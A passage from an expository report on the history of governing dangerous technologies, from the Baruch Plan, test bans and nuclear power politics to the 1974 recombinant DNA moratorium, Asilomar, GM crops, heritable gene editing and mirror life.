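| **American bombs** | Given up in the final stage | Given up late, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months |
| **Violations** | Balance of plants limits any cheat's advantage | Swift punishment, with no veto | National courts punish; veto remains |

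In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, the plan went no further.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. American officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe. The order of the plan's stages was also a problem. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch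 wanted both revealed before deciding whether to continue.

Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb. Oppenheimer had also relied on "denaturing" uranium, a treatment he thought would make reactor fuel useless for weapons, but it did not work.

Public opinion helped put international control on the agenda but gave it weak support. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, domestic pressure made Truman endorse the principle before his secretary of state had sought anything from Moscow in return. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans didn't want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought other countries would soon build one. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 strengthened those who favoured secrecy. Secrecy made planning worse even within the government. One military plan assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven.

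Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. They think it would have needed a much more drastic change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or far less conflict over Europe and Asia. This view fits Dafoe's general theory that competition limits what groups can choose, though both writers acknowledge that the evidence is thinner on the Soviet side. The two superpowers had fewer than 20 atomic bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

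### Fallout and the test ban

Public alarm had a clearer effect on nuclear tests. At the end of February 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific with the force of about 1,000 Hiroshima bombs. Its fallout (radioactive debris) reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to the death of one crew member. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the worldwide opposition that followed. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing harmed health, although its own studies had raised concerns about strontium-90, a radioactive element that enters food and lodges in bones and teeth.

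Scientists gave the public evidence it could understand. The chemist Linus Pauling organised a petition against nuclear weapons testing that more than 9,000 scientists signed. Researchers in St. Louis collected children's milk teeth and found that those of children born in 1963 contained about 50 times as much strontium-90 as those of children born in 1950. A physician presented results from the project to the Senate in support of a test ban, according to *Incisors in the heartland* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

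President Eisenhower worried that foreigners saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In March 1958 the Soviet Union put him under more pressure by announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, and that autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began a moratorium. It lasted almost three years, until Khrushchev ended it in September 1961 during a crisis over Berlin. Because the moratorium was not backed by a binding agreement, both superpowers had stayed ready to resume testing, and they tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

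Negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests because they couldn't settle how to check for underground ones, which can look like earthquakes on seismographs. American officials at first wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three at most, and later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but still allowed underground tests.

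Fallout made testing a political problem and helps explain why a partial ban was worth having, but it was not the only motive. Kennedy also feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and hoped that a treaty would put pressure on China. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both the American and Soviet governments. Burr and Montford judge the treaty a success for public health but a failure to check the arms race, because underground testing became routine. *From the partial test ban treaty to a nuclear weapons free world* (Peace and Health Blog, 2023) observes that much of the public pressure disappeared once the fallout was gone. Campaigners had much more influence on where governments tested weapons than on how fast they developed them.

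### Non-proliferation and inspections

The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had much weaker powers than Oppenheimer's group had proposed. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology.

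The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 fits that lesson fairly well. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. Other members renounced nuclear weapons, gained access to peaceful nuclear technology and accepted the agency's inspections. Inspectors compare a country's accounts of its nuclear material with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect diversion. This works best at sites a government has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency introduced a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

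Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason. American security guarantees made nuclear weapons less necessary for allies such as West Germany and Japan, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Still, the treaty gave governments a reason to allow inspectors in and made it harder for members to pursue weapons secretly after agreeing not to.

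### The nuclear freeze

Around 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York in support of this freeze. That year 18 million Americans voted on freeze proposals in state and local ballots, and 60% of them voted in favour, according to Outrider's *Nuclear freeze movement*.

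President Reagan's administration lobbied Congress against the nuclear freeze, and Reagan claimed that Soviet agents had instigated the movement. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, the historian Lawrence Wittner argues that officials nevertheless adapted their arms control policy to public opinion. One conservative campaigner complained at the time that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration", but Wittner considers this an exaggeration.

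Other historians give the movement less credit. It declined after Reagan announced a missile defence programme in 1983 and won re-election by a landslide in 1984, when his opponent's party supported a freeze. Many voters evidently liked the idea of a freeze but cared more about other issues. The superpowers signed a treaty abolishing their medium-range land-based missiles in 1987, after the movement had faded and Mikhail Gorbachev had become Soviet leader. The campaign probably made Reagan more willing to negotiate, but the superpowers never adopted the freeze.

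### Three Mile Island and the fall in reactor orders

Governments and industry promoted nuclear power long before citizens organised against it. In 1957 about 750,000 people visited an exhibition near Amsterdam that featured a small working reactor. The organisers hoped to make the Dutch "atomic minded". *Engaging the Atom* (Kaijser, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2021) describes similar campaigns on both sides of the Iron Curtain. In the 1970s, large protest movements formed over accidents, radioactive waste and the use of reactor material in weapons.

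On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The health effects were small by most estimates. But support for building more nuclear plants fell from about 60% to 45%, and opposition rose from about 30% to 45%, according to polls collected by the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap. Support recovered within months and then fell again, partly because an official report brought the accident back into the news.

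As a focusing event, the accident drew on distrust and fears that already existed. Its size doesn't explain the reaction, since earlier American reactor accidents had killed people and attracted much less attention. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a company covering up a near-meltdown, had opened less than two weeks before. The plant's owners gave reassurances that they then had to withdraw, and the accident filled about 40% of television's evening news in the first week.

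Orders for American reactors had fallen sharply before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the accident did not start the decline. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978. Kaijser and colleagues report that construction starts worldwide peaked at 44 reactors in 1975.

Falling demand growth explains much of the timing. Americans had been using about 7% more electricity each year, enough to double consumption in a decade, and utilities had ordered plants on the assumption that this would continue. After the 1973 oil shock, growth fell by more than half. Utilities also cancelled coal plants, which antinuclear campaigners weren't fighting.

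Cost was the other main problem. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2008 that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. High interest rates made delays more expensive.

Regulation and protest are harder to separate from cost. In 1971 opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a court ruling that forced the government to examine the environmental effects of reactors much more thoroughly. The resulting delay could count as a cost, an effect of regulation or a success for protesters, so adding up separate percentages for each would count it more than once.

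Protest and regulation don't explain all the cost, however. The energy analyst Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that reactor costs also rose in France, where opponents had little power. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* argues that the usual reactor design needs expensive vigilance regardless of public opinion. California's Diablo Canyon plant, for example, needs more than seven times as many workers as a fossil-fuel plant of similar output.

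In response to the accident, regulators required changes at plants that were operating or under construction, and utilities founded an institute to inspect one another's safety practices, a professional norm driven largely by fear of another accident. American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost thirty years. Most plausibly, weak demand and rising costs stopped the orders, while protest, regulation and the accident made existing projects more expensive to finish and new ones riskier to start.

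### Why countries chose differently

Comparing countries is useful because all of them faced the oil shock and many had strong protest movements. In 1986 the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He proposed that a movement's success depended on how open the political system was to new demands and how well the government could carry out its policies.

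France's political system gave opponents of nuclear power little influence and allowed the government to carry out its plans. The government launched a huge reactor programme in 1974 without a vote in parliament, and a single state-owned utility built it. In July 1977 about 50,000 people marched towards the site of Superphénix, an experimental reactor near Lyon. Police blocked them with force, and one demonstrator died. The French anti-nuclear movement then gave up mass demonstrations. France went on to get around 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, although public support for it had been similar in countries where opponents prevailed.

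West Germany's main parties also supported nuclear power at first, but opponents could influence policy through protests, the courts and a new party. In February 1975 farmers and winegrowers occupied a reactor site at Wyhl, and after police removed them, about 30,000 people returned. A long series of court cases followed, and the utility never built the reactor. The Green Party, which grew partly out of such protests, entered parliament in 1983 and the federal government in 1998. That government passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government delayed the phase-out in 2010, then reversed itself after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, and replacing the nuclear power was costly.

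In November 1978, Austrians voted in a referendum against opening the country's only nuclear power station, which was already complete at Zwentendorf. The result was 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than the reactor. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month. The narrow result shows that the decision to hold a referendum can determine whether a technology is used.

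Sweden's political system was open to opponents of nuclear power early on, and an antinuclear party led the government from 1976. All three options in a 1980 referendum involved an eventual phase-out, and parliament set a deadline of 2010. But supporters could use that openness too. Governments closed only two of the country's twelve reactors, and parliament dropped the phase-out in 2010. Opponents had more lasting success over waste. After local people repeatedly resisted test drilling, the industry promised in 1992 not to force a repository on any municipality, and it eventually chose a site in one that already had a nuclear plant.

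Openness therefore predicts that a government will respond to pressure, but not that it will abandon the technology. France offers some evidence for this. François Mitterrand cancelled a reactor at Plogoff in Brittany after winning the presidency in 1981, and a coalition that included the Greens decided in 1997 to close Superphénix. In both cases, power had shifted towards opponents before the policy changed.

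Other explanations are possible. France had little oil or gas of its own and an atomic weapons programme to support, whereas Austria had plentiful hydroelectric power and could more easily do without Zwentendorf. Scholars also knew most of the outcomes when they classified the political systems, and with so few countries it is easy to find a classification that fits the results.

### The nuclear revival

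Much of this steering has since weakened. In May 2025, Belgium's parliament repealed its nuclear phase-out law and Sweden's parliament approved state support for new reactors. President Trump signed orders the same month to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050 and to require decisions on new reactor licences within 18 months. Gallup found in March 2025 that 61% of Americans favoured nuclear energy, up from 44% in 2016. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 59% wanted more nuclear plants, up from 43% in 2020.

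Demand for electricity is growing again, partly because of AI. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for twenty years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor's owner had closed it in 2019 because it was losing money, and now planned to reopen it. But public support doesn't make new reactors cheap. The two most recent American ones, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, began operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate.

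Bans on nuclear power have lasted best where governments wrote them into the constitution or dismantled the plants. Austria gave its ban constitutional force in 1999 and has kept it. In Germany, a poll for the broadcaster ARD in April 2023 found that 59% thought abandoning nuclear power was wrong and 34% thought it was right, but the closures went ahead that month. By 2025 the owners were dismantling the reactors, so a government that wanted nuclear power back would probably have to build new ones.

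## Historical case: genetic engineering, from the 1974 moratorium to germline editing

In 1974 eleven American biologists publicly asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on certain genetic experiments, and as far as anyone knows, everyone did. By contrast, Leó Szilárd had failed in 1939 to persuade physicists in Paris to withhold their results on nuclear fission. The 1974 moratorium became the standard example of scientists restraining themselves, but later disputes over crops, human embryos and artificial microbes show how much its success depended on the circumstances.

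### The 1973 concerns and the Berg letter

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined together from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His group also considered putting the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg in alarm. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* step, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Donald Fredrickson was involved in much of what followed because from 1975 he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

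Molecular biologists sometimes resisted or broke safety rules that a colleague proposed. In 1971, Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at NIH, was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients acknowledged the hazards and took precautions. James Watson, who had co-discovered DNA's structure and ran Cold Spring Harbor, listed ways he could force Lewis to hand over the viruses. NIH later made recipients sign the kind of agreement Lewis wanted, and a number of them broke it.

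In 1972 researchers found an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the loose ends stick to any other DNA cut in the same way. By June 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had used it to join two plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA, that carried resistance to different antibiotics. When Boyer described the work at a conference in New Hampshire, someone exclaimed, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two participants asked the chairs for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, and agreed to publish their request.

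The Academy turned to Berg, who met a handful of colleagues in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments. In July they and several others published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), usually called the Berg letter. They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

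- making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have, or combinations of resistance not found in nature
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA that copies itself

They also advised caution in adding other animal DNA to bacteria, asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer.

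### Why the halt held

In *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study of the episode's possible lessons for AI safety, Grace (2015) concluded that scientists universally followed the moratorium. Several factors made compliance easier than it sounds.

Researchers could tell whether an experiment was on the list, and most of molecular biology was not. But when the journal Nature reprinted the letter, it dropped a word, so the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson thought Berg's group had banned research he had been doing for years, and he protested at once.

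Few laboratories had yet mastered the technique, and the people best placed to break the moratorium, including Boyer and Cohen, had signed the letter. This advantage would not have lasted, because the new methods, as Grace notes, suddenly allowed almost any interested biologist to make risky organisms.

NIH paid for the vast majority of American recombinant DNA projects and supported some European laboratories. It had not yet issued any rules, but a scientist who depended on its grants had good reason not to defy a committee of the National Academy. Secret work would also have brought little reward, since academic scientists gain credit by publishing first. In the two-company game discussed earlier, these conditions would correspond to a high chance of detection and a small prize for racing.

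The pause was also short, and everyone knew that a meeting within months would reconsider it. Nobody yet had a product to sell. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, in 1976, after the pause had ended. Because all these conditions were present at once, we can't tell from this case which of them the moratorium needed.

### Asilomar, February 1975

The international meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Berg drew up the final invitation list, which included about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries, nearly all of them molecular biologists. A few lawyers spoke. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted the absence of ecologists.

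The organisers limited the meeting to the safety of experiments. They deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, although Grace thinks worries about both may have helped prompt the meeting. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. Participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it.

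The participants argued instead about containment. One working group proposed an elaborate classification of experiments, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that its recommendations would become law. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without such restrictions. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, argued for "biological containment", using bacteria and viruses so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. That night some participants stayed up to design a safer virus.

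On the third evening the lawyers explained negligence and strict liability, and one suggested that the US secretary of labor might gain authority over the research. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. If so, the restraint that people remember as voluntary was partly a response to the threat of outside regulation.

The organising committee worked through the night on a draft. The next morning participants agreed overwhelmingly that research should resume with safeguards. They then argued over details until lunch, when Berg called for a vote on the whole document. Cohen protested that he couldn't support a statement without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and Lederberg.

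The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that containment match the estimated risk, with four levels from minimal to high. Standards would start strict and change as knowledge improved. Some experiments would remain off limits for the time being: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, using toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of organisms able to make harmful products.

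### The NIH guidelines

An NIH committee adopted the provisional statement the day after the conference, as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the four levels of physical containment.

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
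| **P1** | Standard microbiological practice |
| **P2** | A few additions, such as avoiding airborne droplets |
| **P3** | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, so that air flows in and not out |
| **P4** | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the deadliest known pathogens |

A separate scale covered biological containment. EK1 required only the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel. EK2 required a weakened strain, with about one bacterium in 100 million expected to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required researchers to test the weakened strain by feeding it to animals.

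NIH could withhold funding from anyone who broke the rules. It had no such power over companies, though Grace reports that they generally followed the guidelines. Academic compliance was good but imperfect. Early in 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was competing with Harvard to copy the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, and the public learned of the breach months later.

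The guidelines may also have influenced how scientists first made human insulin in bacteria. Genentech and its collaborators succeeded in 1978 with a chemically synthesized gene, which required much less containment under the guidelines than natural human DNA. Their Harvard rivals were using natural DNA and had to run their experiment in a high-security laboratory in England, where it failed because of contamination. Genentech might have won even without this advantage.

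### Cambridge and Congress

In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard's notice in a local newspaper's classified section did not mention recombinant DNA. Some Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and a weekly paper took up the story. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had often clashed with the university, called public hearings. One protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*.

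Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that Vellucci shifted the debate from national research policy to the health of people living near the laboratory, which a city had legal power to protect. When Vellucci asked the dean of Harvard's public health school how he would feel if the laboratory were in his own town, the dean admitted that he would sympathise with the mayor.

In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* described the moratorium as covering only P3 and P4 work, though later accounts often say it covered all recombinant DNA research. The council also appointed a citizens' review board whose members included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* recounts that the board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25. In January 1977 the board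 unanimously recommended allowing the research with safeguards slightly stricter than NIH's. The council made almost all the board's recommendations law the next month, and even Vellucci voted in favour.

The citizens reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar, although most had no stake in the research. They had set aside what they called the "philosophical issues" as outside their task. The procedure delayed Harvard's scientists by about seven months, while researchers elsewhere could continue their work.

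Scheffler thinks Cambridge's law eventually helped the biotechnology industry, because companies and investors knew what the city would allow. In 1982 a technician at Biogen in Cambridge poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company had to answer to city officials, but they did not force it out. By 2024, about 90 communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules. It is hard to say how much these rules helped the industry, since Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology companies to Cambridge anyway.

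A 1977 bill sponsored by Senator Edward Kennedy would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Burke Zimmerman, then a congressional staff member, wrote in his discussion paper *The Recombinant DNA Act* that everyone involved agreed the NIH guidelines should set the safety standards. Kennedy's bill and its rivals failed because they were so detailed that they attracted one amendment after another, and because many scientists feared repression.

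Politicians also disagreed over whether federal rules should override local ones. Universities wanted them to, while environmental groups wanted towns to keep their powers. The Harvard Crimson traced much of Harvard's lobbying to its friction with Cambridge. A simpler bill would have applied the containment rules to companies for two years, with inspections and fines of $5,000, but Congress didn't pass that either.

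Meanwhile the case for legislation was weakening. Specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous pathogen. NIH began to relax its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and scientists had done millions of them without documented harm to public health.

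### Self-government and its critics

In Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos, who organised a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in 2025, distinguishes three common accounts of the original conference. Some people see it as a model of responsible self-government, some as a needless injury to science, and some as an elite gathering. Watson came to favour the second account and called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine.

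Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, argue that scientists' openness encouraged officials to accept guidelines that could be loosened as evidence came in. By contrast, governments often regulate other hazards only after harm has occurred, or keep strict rules after learning that a risk is small.

This is a good argument for adjustable rules, but the case doesn't show whether the precautions would have prevented a disaster. Grace points out that the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. The weakened *E. coli* was also hardier than its designers believed. The scientists wanted to continue their research and avoid regulation, so she is unsure that they would have given up the experiments if the work had looked more dangerous but strong evidence was lacking.

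Critics object mainly to who chose the questions. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, an anniversary essay in Science, argues that self-regulation may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while but has ultimately bred "reactive distrust". In *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), the linguist who writes the blog Making Science Public suggests that the scientists performed responsibility before witnesses, announcing their own restraint before anyone else could impose it. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), the science policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy argues that the conference may have made scientists less able to consider public concerns around the world.

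Berg and Singer reply that they left out ethics deliberately, because time was short and applications such as altering humans were speculative. They were probably right that a wider agenda would have prevented agreement in four days. But the participants could have dealt with safety first without closing the matter to outsiders, and they could have discussed the letter from Science for the People.

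Hurlbut's claim about distrust is harder to assess. Americans lived through the controversy most directly, yet later accepted genetically modified food more readily than Europeans did. Berg saw a limit to the Asilomar approach. In a 2008 essay in Nature, he argued that publicly funded scientists must agree on rules with the wider public early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

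### Genetically modified crops

Companies dominated the development of genetically modified (GM) crops. In 1996 American farmers began to grow soybeans that Monsanto, an agricultural company, had engineered to survive its weedkiller. Exporters shipped them to Europe mixed with ordinary beans, so shoppers couldn't tell which foods contained them. In March of that year, after years of telling the public that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, and the public no longer put much trust in official promises about food safety.

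Europeans did not reject GM food from the start. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling tomato purée labeled as made from GM tomatoes. It cost less than the ordinary kind and sold well for a time.

Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against GM imports, and activists destroyed trial crops. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and the largest supermarkets followed in 1999. They had little to lose, because GM soya offered shoppers no obvious benefit. Competition usually pushes companies to adopt a technology, but here it pushed them to drop one, because a rival could advertise that its food contained no GM soya.

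National governments had a say in European Union approvals of genetically modified (GM) products. New approvals stopped after October 1998, although no law ordered a moratorium. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The EU passed the rules in 2003, and the European Commission ended the halt in May 2004 by approving imports of a GM sweetcorn. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.

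The EU resumed approvals of GM crops, but little cultivation followed. Farmers there still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, mostly in Spain. Since 2015 EU countries have been able to ban cultivation without proving a risk to health or the environment, and 17 soon did so across their territory. Europe still imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed. Opponents have affected what European farmers plant much more than how much GM produce Europe uses.

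In 1986 American officials decided to regulate biotechnology products under existing laws rather than create a new law for the technique. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration concluded that most GM foods needed no special approval. GM varieties now cover more than 90% of American land planted with maize, soybeans or cotton. But large buyers could stop a crop in the United States too. Monsanto withdrew a GM potato in 2001 after fast-food chains and processors turned against it, and in 2004 it shelved a GM wheat because American farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. The difference between the United States and Europe is therefore partly due to which crops were visible to shoppers, as well as to regulation and trust.

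In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that GM rules apply to gene-edited plants, whose own DNA breeders alter at chosen places. In December 2025 negotiators for EU governments and the European Parliament agreed to exempt edited plants from most of those rules if conventional breeding could also have produced them, though suppliers must label the seed. The exemption doesn't cover plants edited to tolerate weedkiller or produce a known insecticide.

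### Heritable human editing

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the change can pass to every later generation. Scientists had a norm against it long before they could do it well. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that many scientists thought it "should not even be considered" without clear medical value and complete assurance of safety. A 1997 European treaty prohibited germline editing in the countries that ratified the treaty.

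From 2013 CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, made it much easier to edit human cells. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. In 2017 a committee of the American national academies was more permissive, saying that trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict conditions.

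In November 2018 journalists revealed that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, had used CRISPR on embryos that became twin girls. A third child from an edited embryo was born the next year. He Jiankui wanted to make the children resistant to HIV, which their fathers had. Clinics could already reliably prevent fathers from passing on the virus, so the girls faced the unknown risks of editing for little medical gain. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. In December 2019 a Chinese court found that He Jiankui and two colleagues had forged ethics documents and practised medicine illegally. It sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000.

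Several American scientists had known of He Jiankui's plan or the first pregnancy. Some tried to talk him out of it, but none made it public. Although they shared a norm against editing babies, they evidently had none that required them to report a colleague. Regulation was also weak. The Innovative Genomics Institute reports that Anna Middleton, who directs a centre on ethics and science at Cambridge University, was troubled by the lack of oversight. She thinks that scientists who decide such matters without consulting the public risk losing its trust.

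China made it a crime in 2021 to implant an edited human embryo, with sentences of up to seven years. In a 2020 survey of national policies, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. Many of these bans came before He Jiankui's breach. The United States relies on a measure that Congress first passed in 2015 and has kept renewing, which stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of heritable editing.

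The norm against heritable editing is still open to challenge. South African research guidelines published in 2024 appeared to leave room for it, and in November 2026 Wits University reported on a national dialogue about whether the country should ever allow it.

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, proposed that governments halt clinical use of germline editing for perhaps five years. In May 2025 three organisations representing the researchers and companies that develop gene and cell therapies called for a ten-year halt. Most of their members treat existing patients, whose children don't inherit the changes, and another scandal could damage that work. A moratorium leaves open who will decide when it ends. *A Reset for Bioethics*, by Jasanoff, Hurlbut and colleagues, calls for a broader reform, a new way of debating such technologies that corrects the failings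 of earlier deliberations.

Some companies are preparing for that decision. Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing can be made safe. Its backers include Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio have similar ambitions. Preventive says it will not proceed to births unless research shows the method is safe, but the Wall Street Journal reported that it had looked at countries where rules might be looser, including the United Arab Emirates.

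Three-person IVF suggests what could happen next with germline editing. The technique combines the parents' DNA with a small amount from a second woman's egg. American rules prohibit it, but a STAT investigation in late 2026 found that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it to foreign patients. NIH can withhold grants from scientists who depend on them, but a company with private investors can operate from a single permissive country if patients are willing to travel there.

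### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise or digest it, so it could spread unchecked.

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to efforts to create mirror bacteria. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that they backed the call with a 299-page technical assessment. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), their central fear was that the microbes could evade immunity and cause disease in people, animals and plants. Some signatories had worked towards mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who abandoned the project.

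The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Berg's group had acted when the experiments were already possible, and crop regulators had acted when the products were already on sale. In terms of the Collingridge dilemma, this warning came while it was still easy to change course, and the scientists could already describe the harm in detail, which is unusual at such an early stage. Nobody makes money from mirror bacteria, so a halt threatens few livelihoods.

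Many institutions have responded, mostly with non-binding measures. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. Participants at the 2025 anniversary meeting at Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The World Health Organization published an explanation of the danger in February 2026, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). BBC Science Focus reports that the UN's scientific advisory board concluded the next month that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of its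 parts.

Scientists disagree about which of those parts to restrict. Mirror proteins last longer in the body and could make useful drugs. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes a debate in Nature that September about whether research on mirror versions of biological molecules should stop. Ting Zhu, a biochemist who builds such molecules and took part in the debate, regards a living mirror organism as a distant prospect and opposes broad limits on the chemistry. Others want to stop earlier, at components such as a mirror ribosome, the machine cells use to make proteins, because building one would bring a living mirror cell much closer. The Berg letter could name two types of experiment to avoid, but a similar line is harder to draw here because almost every step towards a mirror organism also has a useful purpose.

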